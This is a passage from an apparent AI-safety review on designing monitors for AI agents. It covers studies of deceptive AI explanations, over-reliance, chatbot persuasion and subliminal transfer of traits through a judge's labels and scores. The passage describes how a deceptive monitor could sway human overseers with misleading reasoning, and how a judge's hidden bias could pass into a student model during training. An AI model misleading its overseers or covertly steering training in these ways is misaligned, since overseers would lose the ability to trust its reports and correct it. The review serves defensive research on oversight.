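If the figures are taken at face value, the label alone supplied about 70% of the combined effect in both columns, so deleting the explanation would have removed about 30%. The remaining effect was still substantial. The word "false" beside a true headline lowered belief by 1.72 points on a scale four points wide.

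Reflective thinking and self-reported knowledge did little to protect people from deceptive AI feedback. Danry and colleagues gave participants a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. High scorers were not significantly better at resisting deceptive feedback, with or without an explanation. Participants who said they knew a lot about a topic resisted bare deceptive labels no better than others, and they believed false headlines more when given a deceptive explanation. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, and a trained overseer might do better. Bare deceptive labels had more effect on people who reported more trust in the AI, which suggests that a label's influence depends largely on trust in its source. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so being persuaded may have raised it.

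Readers can also find fault with an explanation. The researchers classed a deceptive explanation as logically invalid if its claims, even when true, would not show that the label was right. On false headlines, invalid explanations lowered belief by 0.35 points (p = 0.02). This is described as an increase in one sentence of the preprint, but the coefficient is negative and the discussion section treats it as a decrease. The decrease is about as large as the 0.32 points that explanations had added, although the two figures come from separate regressions.

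The result for true headlines fits less well. The estimate was −0.31, which would mean that bad logic made a deceptive explanation more effective, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The evidence that readers catch faulty reasoning is therefore weak. Still, a company that adopts fixed verdicts removes the reasoning that readers could check, along with its persuasive effect.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version, drops the trivia and keeps only the headlines. With 589 participants and 11,780 ratings, it reaches the same conclusions about labels, explanations and logic. The trivia is no great loss, since one item printed in the preprint counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and presents the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

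The claim in both titles, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less secure than the comparison between labels and explanations. According to the preprint, the researchers had not preregistered the analysis comparing deceptive and honest explanations, meaning they hadn't committed to it before collecting the data. The MIT Media Lab project page *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* also lists a paper whose title describes deceptive systems as "just as convincing as honest" ones.

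The explanations came from GPT-3, and better models already existed when the preprint appeared. The researchers partly made up for this by having it write several explanations for each headline and keeping the best. Explanations get better as models improve, but the word "false" stays the same, so with a current model the explanation would probably account for more than 30% of the effect, and removing it would do more good. The same may be true of the bridge dilemma, where the deleted arguments were a few sentences from the first public version of ChatGPT.

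### Evidence without a verdict

A monitor could also leave out its conclusion and give the overseer only the material for a decision. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants checked whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

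Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to people, much as the haulage monitor does when it escalates.

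The main experiment tested what people should see when they take over such a case. Nine of ten separate groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the tenth saw none of it. The groups averaged 72 people each. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last figure is not published but is estimated from the others.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
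|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and label | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quotations were the only format that helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With the reasoning and label added, people did even better when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than people with no help. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

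The results for a bare label are ambiguous. Over-reliance was statistically significant when people saw a label with a confidence figure (p = 0.042) or with reasoning (p < 0.001), but not when they saw the label alone. People who saw a bare label still did worse on the assistant's errors than people without help, so the result doesn't show that bare labels are harmless. The study was also too small to show that adding a confidence figure makes much difference. Among the formats that missed significance, the largest estimated effect was −0.343, hardly smaller than the −0.356 for a label with a confidence figure. The estimate for a label with reasoning was about twice as large, at −0.768. Reasons therefore seem to make over-reliance on a wrong label worse, as they did with deceptive labels on headlines.

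People over-relied on the assistant even though the interface warned in several places that its output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and label still over-relied on them.

The results changed when the researchers later returned to the same pool of participants, who had more practice by then. People working alone got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the assistant's full output, including its label and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). This was not a controlled test of experience, and some participants had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime. But an overseer who has done the job for months is more like these participants than like beginners.

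Another group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This group showed no over-reliance, but its accuracy of 64.9% was no higher than that of people without help. Its members had twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest that their attention may have lapsed.

The quotations-only format comes closest to testing a monitor that can quote but not comment. The experiment was easier than the haulage company's problem in two ways. The assistant was trying to be helpful, and nobody tested one that chose its quotations to mislead. The task also had a right answer. A web page can settle whether strawberries contain vitamin C, but quotations from the driver's message show only what he said, not whether the company should break his confidence. Software checked that every quotation was genuine, and the company could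 do the same. The overseer can also compare quotations with the original message, whereas a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

### What current models can do with free text

All three experiments used text from models now several generations old. Newer studies show how persuasive free text can be today, but none of them includes a group that saw only a verdict.

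The debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the AI systems moved people's views on British policy 13.9 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader.

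The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The slowed version, with its 50-word messages, made about 12, and its effect was roughly 30% smaller. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This correlation between group averages doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

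Participants also failed to notice when they were being misinformed. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This weakens the case for giving overseers the monitor's reasons to check. Overseers may be able to check a reason if they have the log and the time, but not by judging how it sounds.

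Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The stakes were low, and the effect on giving had disappeared when people were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. The shift in political views had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is reassuring for elections, but it doesn't help with monitors, because an overseer acts on a recommendation within minutes and could be talked into forwarding the driver's message long before the effect wears off.

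For moral questions, the recent evidence is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and two weeks later it was 4.67. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

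The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift the same way when people answer a question twice. The neutral conversations covered a mixture of high and low ratings, so any drift in them could have cancelled out. Drift could therefore have been mistaken for the chatbot's influence, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Because the study had so few participants, it is best read as a sign that conversation can shift moral views, not as a measure of how much.

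These studies describe an extreme case, since the models had instructions to persuade and could answer each objection. A monitor's free-text report is a single message, and an honest monitor isn't trying to win an argument. But if the haulage company lets its overseer question the monitor about a verdict, a hostile monitor would be able to argue its case in conversation, where current models are most persuasive.

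### Why the results differ

Removing the reasons didn't reduce the influence of the advice in the bridge dilemma. It reduced the influence by about 30% with headlines, and in the fact-checking study reasons made the assistant's errors more harmful. One likely explanation is that reasons add more when they supply facts the reader doesn't have. A false explanation of a headline supplies apparent facts, such as a bus tour. In the bridge dilemma everybody already knows the facts, and an argument can only point to considerations that most people would think of themselves. The driver's case contains both kinds of question. Whether he blacked out twice this week is a matter of fact, and a dishonest monitor could use free text to exaggerate it. But it is a moral question whether two blackouts justify breaking a confidence, and there a bare "allow" might sway the overseer as much as a page of argument.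 This remains a conjecture, because no experiment has yet varied both the kind of question and the presence of reasons.

The effect of giving reasons also depends on whether the monitor is honest. If it is deceptive, its reasons can only do harm, and Danry and colleagues give some idea of how much. If it is honest but fallible, reasons help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong, so their value depends on how often it is right. As a rough estimate from the fact-checking results, people would be more accurate with the full output than with quotations alone only if the assistant was right in more than about three-quarters of the cases they saw. This assumes that their accuracy when the assistant was right, and when it was wrong, stayed as it was in the table.

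The haulage monitor would fall well short of that, since fewer than half of its flags were correct. Overseers mostly see the difficult cases and the false alarms, so a monitor that is very accurate over 10,000 actions may still be unreliable on the few hundred it passes to a person. The estimate comes from inexperienced fact-checkers, and the practised group did not benefit significantly from either format. But adding the label and reasoning to the quotations did not raise overall accuracy in either group.

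The experiments also differed in when people saw the advice. Subjects in the bridge experiment read it before deciding, whereas participants in the headline experiment gave a rating first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. The haulage company could do the same by having the overseer record a provisional decision on the driver before the monitor's score appears. This wouldn't remove the score's influence, since false labels on headlines swayed people who had already answered, but it would take little effort and would record how often the overseer changes a decision after seeing the score.

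The subjects in these experiments saw one dilemma, 20 headlines or a few dozen sentences, not months of verdicts. Over a longer period, an overseer might learn where the monitor is unreliable, but only if the outcomes become known. The company eventually finds out whether a fuel order was fraudulent, so the overseer can learn how far to trust the monitor on fraud. In contested cases, the right answer may never become known. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as a field that may lack a reliable answer key, and without one the overseer can't discover whether the monitor gives bad advice about confidences.

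The choice of labels may matter as much as the absence of reasons. The bare advice in the bridge experiment was a judgment about what was right, as "allow" and "block" are. "Escalate" refers a case to an overseer without recommending an answer. Combining it with quotations would come close to the format that worked best in the fact-checking study, but no published experiment has tested that combination on a moral question. An overseer might still read "escalate" as a hint that something is wrong, especially if the monitor rarely uses it for actions that turn out to be acceptable.

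## Training experiments: hidden signals in labels and scores

An overseer uses a verdict to settle one case, but training software uses many verdicts to adjust a model's weights so that outputs like the approved ones become more likely and outputs like the rejected ones less likely. If the haulage company trained its next scheduling agent on a month of its monitor's verdicts, about 300,000 in all, a slant too slight to notice in any one verdict could add up. Magistrali and colleagues and Kim and Choi both ran judge experiments that tested an extreme form of this, where the judge's trait has nothing to do with the text it reviews.

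### Subliminal learning

Both experiments build on work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text has no visible connection with the trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any continuation that contains anything else, and a student model trains on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models and, for four animals, in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

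When Nief and colleagues reran the experiment on small open models, the effect proved fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size the user sets. Add-ons that were too small or too large transmitted little, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The test prompt also had to resemble the training prompt. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers if the researchers kept the default system prompt from training, but in no more than 13% if they removed it. The rate before training was 9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply to them.

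### Choosing the best and worst of five

In subliminal learning the biased model writes the training text, but in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment only the judge's choices could carry the bias. The neutral student, a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the same model served as judge, but the researchers didn't ask for its opinion. They calculated how probable each list was under two system prompts, one saying that the model loved the target animal and one saying only that it was a helpful assistant, and took the difference:

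Δs = log p(list | animal prompt) − log p(list | neutral prompt)

For example, a list with a log-probability of −39.2 under the cat prompt and −40.0 under the neutral one would score +0.8. The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected answer.

Magistrali and colleagues trained students on these pairs in three ways. Some students only imitated the preferred lists. Others were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred list relative to the rejected one, and a third group did both in turn. Any training on number lists might shift a model's answers about animals, so they also trained students with the labels swapped, which should reverse the shift if the labels carried the preference. A control student learned from pairs that the judge ranked with the neutral prompt alone.

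The researchers then asked each student a multiple-choice question about favourite animals, in 50 different wordings, and recorded the probability it gave to the target. The table shows the shift relative to the control student, apparently in percentage points, with the normal labels first and the swapped labels second.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.90 / −0.32 | +1.98 / −0.28 | +1.04 / −0.31 |
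| DPO | +5.47 / −7.87 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +0.29 / −1.07 |
| Imitation, then DPO | +2.13 / −4.44 | +8.01 / −4.12 | +4.47 / −0.01 |
| Training on a biased teacher's own numbers | +6.52 | +1.40 | +4.64 |

Every shift went in the predicted direction, though several were close to zero. Magistrali and colleagues report a larger effect for cats and lions than ordinary subliminal learning produced, but they compare the full gap between the normal and swapped students with a shift in only one direction. On a like-for-like comparison, DPO on the judge's choices moved the student further than the teacher's own numbers did only for lions, and less far for cats and pandas.

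In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the judge ranked those. The transfer strengthened only under imitation, although the abstract describes it as strengthening over successive rounds. Under imitation, the gap between normal and swapped students grew from 1.2 to 1.9 points for cats, from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions and from 1.4 to 1.9 for pandas. Under DPO, which had produced the large effects, the gap shrank from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas. A company that trains each generation of agents on the same monitor's verdicts therefore can't assume that a hidden bias will grow or that it will fade.

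### How much a choice carries

Magistrali and colleagues count one bit per training example, but their judge's scores determined which two lists formed each pair as well as which was better. One bit would be correct if somebody else had picked the pair. Choosing a best and a worst from five lists allows 5 × 4 = 20 outcomes, which can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Imitation used only the best of the five, which can carry up to 2.3 bits. The 30,000 pairs used for DPO could therefore carry about 130,000 bits, roughly what the haulage monitor's three-way verdicts could carry in eight days. Choosing the extremes also gives the student the examples where the judge's bias is strongest.

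A preliminary experiment in the same paper is closer to a real one-bit verdict. The student wrote two lists, and the judge chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities to cancel out position bias. After DPO, they counted how often the student trained on normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did. Successful transfer would put this figure well above 50%. When the judge had only the animal prompt, the figure was 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When earlier training had also given the judge the preference, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

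Magistrali and colleagues take the first set of figures as a sign of robustness against this kind of transfer, but labels with no effect would give a figure near 50%. A figure of 0% means that the two cat students differed on every question, in the wrong direction. Relative to the control, the student trained on normal labels also moved toward cats on 82% of questions, and the student trained on swapped labels did so on 100%. Some side effect of the training probably outweighed any effect of the labels. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a bare choice between two options transmits a preference, or that it is safe.

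All these percentages come from rewordings of one question. Magistrali and colleagues describe training one student for each condition, so a second training run might have given a different result. Kim and Choi repeated every condition in their experiment at least eight times, and the random seed accounted for 96–98% of the variation within a pair of animals.

### Learning from scores alone

Kim and Choi used reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from scores on its own attempts. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is common in training language models. The student attempts each prompt eight times, the judge scores each attempt, and the software converts the scores into advantages:

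advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. One run has 80 steps of 256 attempts each, so the student learns from 20,480 scores. The haulage monitor gives about that many verdicts in two days.

The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, both very small by current standards. They wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and any list that broke the format or contained an animal's name received the lowest score in its group. The judge was the student's own base model, with a preference for one animal given to it by a system prompt or by fine-tuning. Its score was the log-probability it gave to the list. Kim and Choi didn't subtract a neutral score, so the animal preference accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judge's total effect.

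Two students, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 set-ups. In each, Kim and Choi trained twin students from the same starting weights, one under a judge that preferred the first animal of the pair and one under a judge that preferred the second. They measured B, the log of how much likelier a student was to complete a sentence about its preferences with the first animal's name than with the second's, averaged over 40 sentences. The transfer is half the difference between the twins' changes:

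S = ½ (ΔB under the first judge − ΔB under the second judge)

The twin is essential because GRPO also moves the student for reasons unrelated to the animal. In one set-up, B fell by 0.59 under a judge that preferred sloths and by 0.77 under a judge that preferred lemurs. Both students moved toward lemurs, and the sloth judge's influence appeared only as a smaller fall. A company that trained only one student would see no sign that its judge preferred sloths.

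Two of the 48 set-ups produced too few valid lists to test. The 17 established results among the other 46 met a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that on average no more than 5% of such findings should be false. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold but met the paper's own 10% criterion. All 18 moved in the judge's direction, and in six of them the student wrote only numbers. Ten remained under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the set-ups.

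The shifts were small, with S averaging 0.035 across the 18 set-ups. The odds of choosing one animal's name over the other's therefore differed between the twins by about 7%. If one twin chose evenly between the two names, the other would choose one of them just under 52% of the time.

### From the judge's prompt to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages and argue that transfer can fail at any of them. For the first training step, they approximate the effect as

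S ≈ η · N · corr(d, k) · σ_d · σ_k

where η is the learning rate and N is the number of lists. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages, and k measures how far making that list more likely also moves the student toward the first animal. The symbols σ_d and σ_k are the standard deviations of d and k.

Emission means that the judge's animal affects its scores by more than rewording the judge's prompt or fine-tuning the judge again with another seed would. Kim and Choi found emission in 45 of the 46 set-ups. When scoring invented words, judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. The name also shifted judges' preference for large or small numbers, in a way unrelated to the real animal's size.

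Much of this came from the animal's name being in the prompt, regardless of the attitude expressed. Replacing "You love" with "You hate" preserved most of the number preferences. Across six set-ups, students moved toward the animal in five when the judge's prompt said it loved the animal, in three when it said it hated the animal, and in two when it said only that it had read about the animal. A monitor's prompt names many things, including some the monitor is meant to guard against, so stating its values carefully might not prevent this kind of leak.

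Absorption depends on the student. Making the judge's favourite lists more likely must also move the student's preference, which the formula expresses as corr(d, k). This correlation was sometimes negative, in which case the judge's preference initially pushed the student the other way. Across 35 set-ups, the average of corr(d, k) over several versions of the judge correlated moderately with the final transfer (r = 0.49). The set-up with the strongest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

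The third stage, transfer, requires the small pushes to add up over 80 steps instead of cancelling out. As the student changes, it writes different lists, and the correlation can appear, disappear or reverse. The four-stage account therefore explains averages better than individual cases. Kim and Choi used absorption to predict which set-ups would show established transfer, and they were right 57% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time.

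The last stage is behaviour, where the changed preference affects the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve set-ups and found shifts in two, of 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one was in a set-up where transfer had not been established. In another set-up, the preference had moved three times as far as in one of these two, but the student's choices had not changed. One reason is that a preference can move for "sloth" inside a sentence without moving for "Sloth" as the first word of an answer.

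### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' preferences caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges. They split each score into c, the average of the two, and s, half the difference between them, and trained on

reward = c + α · s

With α = 1, each student gets its own judge's score as before, and with α = 0, both get the average. Using the average lowered S from 0.073 to −0.034 in one set-up (p = 0.023) and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another (p = 0.031), both statistically significant drops. The students moved about as far overall as before.

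With α = 0 the twins receive the same reward, so they should not differ systematically. The result is useful as a check, because it shows that the difference between the twins didn't come from some other feature of the experiment. Using this method as a defence would require a second judge that differs from the first only in the unwanted trait, and a company that knew the trait that well could remove it directly. Doubling the difference (α = 2) gave no clear increase in either set-up.

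In a test more directly relevant to restricted formats, Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values that kept only their order. Transfer changed from 0.073 to 0.060 in one set-up and from 0.089 to 0.095 in the other, and neither change was significant. Discarding the exact scores therefore did not remove the signal, though a full ranking of eight lists carries much more information than eight labels of "allow" or "block".

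### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Because a preference for sloths is harmless, Kim and Choi also tested traits that matter for safety. They told judges that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told their counterparts that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve set-ups had 40 pairs of students. The table gives the transfer at the end of training for the set-ups where it was established. Each figure is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across pairs, so it measures how consistent the shift was, not how large.

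| Student and lists | Rude | Harsh | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | – | – | – |
| Llama, numbers | – | – | +0.51 |
| Qwen, invented words | – | +0.95 | +0.42 |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57 | +0.62 | −0.41 |

Four of the six established shifts went in the judge's direction and two went against it. The judge with a preference for being persuasive shifted one Qwen student toward persuasiveness and another away from it, depending on whether the student wrote words or numbers. Rudeness also transferred to the Qwen student that wrote words, but the effect was no longer established by the end of training.

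Kim and Choi conclude that undesirable dispositions can carry over into a student's answers. They measured the probability the student gave to descriptions of itself, such as "I am rude". In three set-ups, all with Qwen, the choices implied by those probabilities moved toward the judge's trait by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi did not test whether the students wrote ruder replies or persuaded anyone. The finding supports concern about judges with bad dispositions, but it doesn't show that a manipulative monitor can train a manipulative agent through scores on unrelated text.

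### Judges from other models

Transfer became much weaker when the judge was not built on the student's own base model. Kim and Choi had Qwen judges score Llama students and Llama judges score Qwen students. The judges' scores still reflected their animals in 45 of 46 set-ups, but the judges favoured different lists, which didn't move the student in the same way. Transfer was not established in any of the 46 set-ups. Each test used eight pairs of students, while every established result with the student's own model used at least 16, so the tests could have missed small effects in individual set-ups. The pooled figures are more informative. The average S was 0.002 with the other family's judges, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.005, compared with an average of 0.016 with the student's own model.

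Using a judge from the student's own family was not enough for transfer either. In eight set-ups where transfer had succeeded, Kim and Choi replaced the judge with a larger model from either family, with about 8 billion parameters. None of the 16 combinations gave an established result, and the average was slightly negative when the judge came from the student's own family. The risk therefore seems greatest when a company uses a copy of a model to judge that model.

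Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a mathematical reason why a shared starting point matters, for a much simpler system. Their teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has some extra outputs with no task. A student with the same initial weights learns to copy only the extra outputs, on random noise, and still becomes better than chance at recognising digits. If each network takes a single training step, the student's digit outputs change by approximately

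Δz ≈ η η_T · M Mᵀ · (−∇ℓ)

where η and η_T are the two learning rates and −∇ℓ is the direction that improves digit recognition. A matrix of the form M Mᵀ can shrink a direction or set it to zero, but it can't turn it around to point backwards, so the student moves toward the right answers or not at all. If the networks start from different weights, the two factors no longer match and the guarantee fails.

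The formula also implies that a teacher with fewer extra outputs passes on less, because the number of extra outputs limits the rank of M Mᵀ, which is the number of independent directions of change that can pass through it. Li and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. The result is consistent with the hope that a student learns less from a narrower output format. But their student copies exact numerical outputs, whereas a monitor's student receives labels or scores for its own text.

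### What this means for a monitor's verdicts

In their main experiments, both teams used log-probabilities as scores instead of asking the judge for a verdict. Log-probabilities capture tiny differences between lists that a model might rate identically on a scale from 1 to 10. No one has yet shown this kind of transfer with a monitor that reads an action and then gives it a severity score.

Coarser scores would probably weaken the signal without reliably removing it. Suppose a hidden bias raises a monitor's underlying assessment by 0.02 points on a 1-to-10 scale. If the assessments are spread evenly, rounding to whole points raises about 2% of the scores by a full point and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average rise is still 0.02. A student would need more verdicts to learn the bias, because rounding adds noise, but the haulage monitor produces 10,000 a day.

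If the monitor could only answer "allow" or "block", the signal would be concentrated in the contested cases. Under GRPO, the student learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all receive the same label, because no attempt scores above the average. Most routine actions would produce such groups. The driver's message might produce mixed labels, since some attempts would forward it and others would keep it private, and a slight bias in the monitor could decide which ones it allows.

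In that case the bias would not need to be subliminal. The experiments used meaningless lists to exclude ordinary meaning, but a monitor reads messages that mean much the same to every language model. If its verdicts favour disclosure, an agent trained on them can learn to disclose, even if the two models are unrelated. Kim and Choi saw a small version of this with invented words, where judges from both families favoured letters from their animal's name. Among the Qwen students that wrote invented words, transfer tended to be greater when the judge from the other family more strongly favoured lists that moved the student (r = 0.84), although no single set-up met the criterion. Choosing a judge from another family therefore protects against accidental matches between two copies of one model, but not against a bias that the student can learn from the content.

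This risk arises only if someone trains a model on the verdicts. The haulage company can let its monitor block and escalate actions for years without passing on any trait in this way, as long as it keeps the verdicts out of later training, including indirect uses. For example, an engineer might build a training set from actions the monitor allowed, delete the labels and treat the result as ordinary company data. The monitor's choices would still determine what the new agent learns from. Magistrali and colleagues trained their imitation students in essentially this way, using only the lists that the judge had preferred, and the students' preferences shifted by one or two points.

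## Classifier experiments: accuracy with and without written reasoning

A monitor limited to one-word verdicts can still reason in writing first, but that takes time and money, and a company with 10,000 actions to review each day may prefer a monitor that answers at once. Several teams have measured how skipping the reasoning affects accuracy. Most of them tested content filters, which sort messages into safe and unsafe. The results depend heavily on how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

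### Higher accuracy, lower recall

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), from Apple, makes the fullest comparison, using two tasks. In safety detection, the model decided whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply was safe. In hallucination detection, it decided whether an answer was faithful to a document supplied with the question. Each model worked in two modes, giving its label either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The researchers tested general models from the Llama and Qwen families, reasoning models that think at length by default, and models fine-tuned for each task.

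They measured accuracy at the default threshold, where the model picks whichever label it assigns the higher probability. They also raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of acceptable inputs, and measured how many bad inputs it still caught. The table gives averages over each task's test sets, listing the result with reasoning before the result without it.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
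|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 77.7% / 80.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), safety | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucination | 83.0% / 71.9% | 35.4% / 46.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8% / 81.4% | 39.2% / 51.8% |

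Reasoning clearly improved most models' accuracy on hallucinations, but on safety the gains were small and two models got worse. On both tasks, every model had lower average recall at the 1% limit when it reasoned.

The fine-tuned safety classifier shows how both can be true. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% of unsafe inputs at its default threshold but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At the haulage company, that rate would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day. If the company accepted no more than 99, the classifier would catch 40 of the day's 100 bad actions without reasoning and 14 with it.

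The advantage of direct answers shrinks as the limit on false positives loosens. Lynx-8B's recall was slightly higher with reasoning at a 5% false-positive rate and 6 points higher at 15%. Reasoning also did better in some cases at 1%. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical papers, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. It already made few false alarms on that set (2.4% at the default threshold), so the limit had little effect on its recall.

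### Confident mistakes

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends on how the classifier ranks its inputs. If it wrongly gives some safe inputs a score of 0.6, a threshold of 0.9 excludes them and keeps the unsafe inputs that scored 0.95. But if it gives those safe inputs 0.99, any threshold that excludes them also excludes most of the unsafe inputs.

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed the fine-tuned safety classifier's scores to the extremes. After reasoning, it gave most inputs a probability of being unsafe below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one safe message, that probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end.

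The probability also rose during reasoning, on average, across all the false positives they examined. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected cases that the model ended up flagging, which were bound to end with a high probability. Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others. Reasoning leaves fewer false alarms, but their scores are harder to distinguish from those of genuine threats.

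As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues run the model in both modes and average the two scores. Suppose a safe message and an unsafe one both score 0.99 after reasoning, but score 0.20 and 0.85 when the model answers directly. The averages are about 0.60 and 0.92, so the direct scores separate two messages that reasoning scored the same. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. For Qwen2.5-32B on safety, it gave slightly better accuracy than reasoning did (82.2%) and most of the recall of direct answers (33.0%). The researchers do not report the effect of averaging on the fine-tuned safety classifier, which had lost the most recall among the fine-tuned models.

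Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped less. On one set of chatbot messages, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers still did better overall.

### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

The fine-tuned safety classifier had trained on examples that included reasoning, which may have put its direct answers at a disadvantage. Na (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by training separate copies of one small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. Some copies learned to write reasoning before the label, and others learned to write only the label. Their average F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Training a classifier to answer directly therefore did not reduce its accuracy on this kind of task.

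Na suggests that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When he had a reasoning classifier write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. But a model that reasons its way to the same answer each time would be just as stable. In a more direct test, Na trained a simple probe to read the verdict from the model's internal state, and the probe's average confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. However, an average can stay flat while individual cases move in both directions, as they did when Llama-3-8B corrected some false alarms and added new ones.

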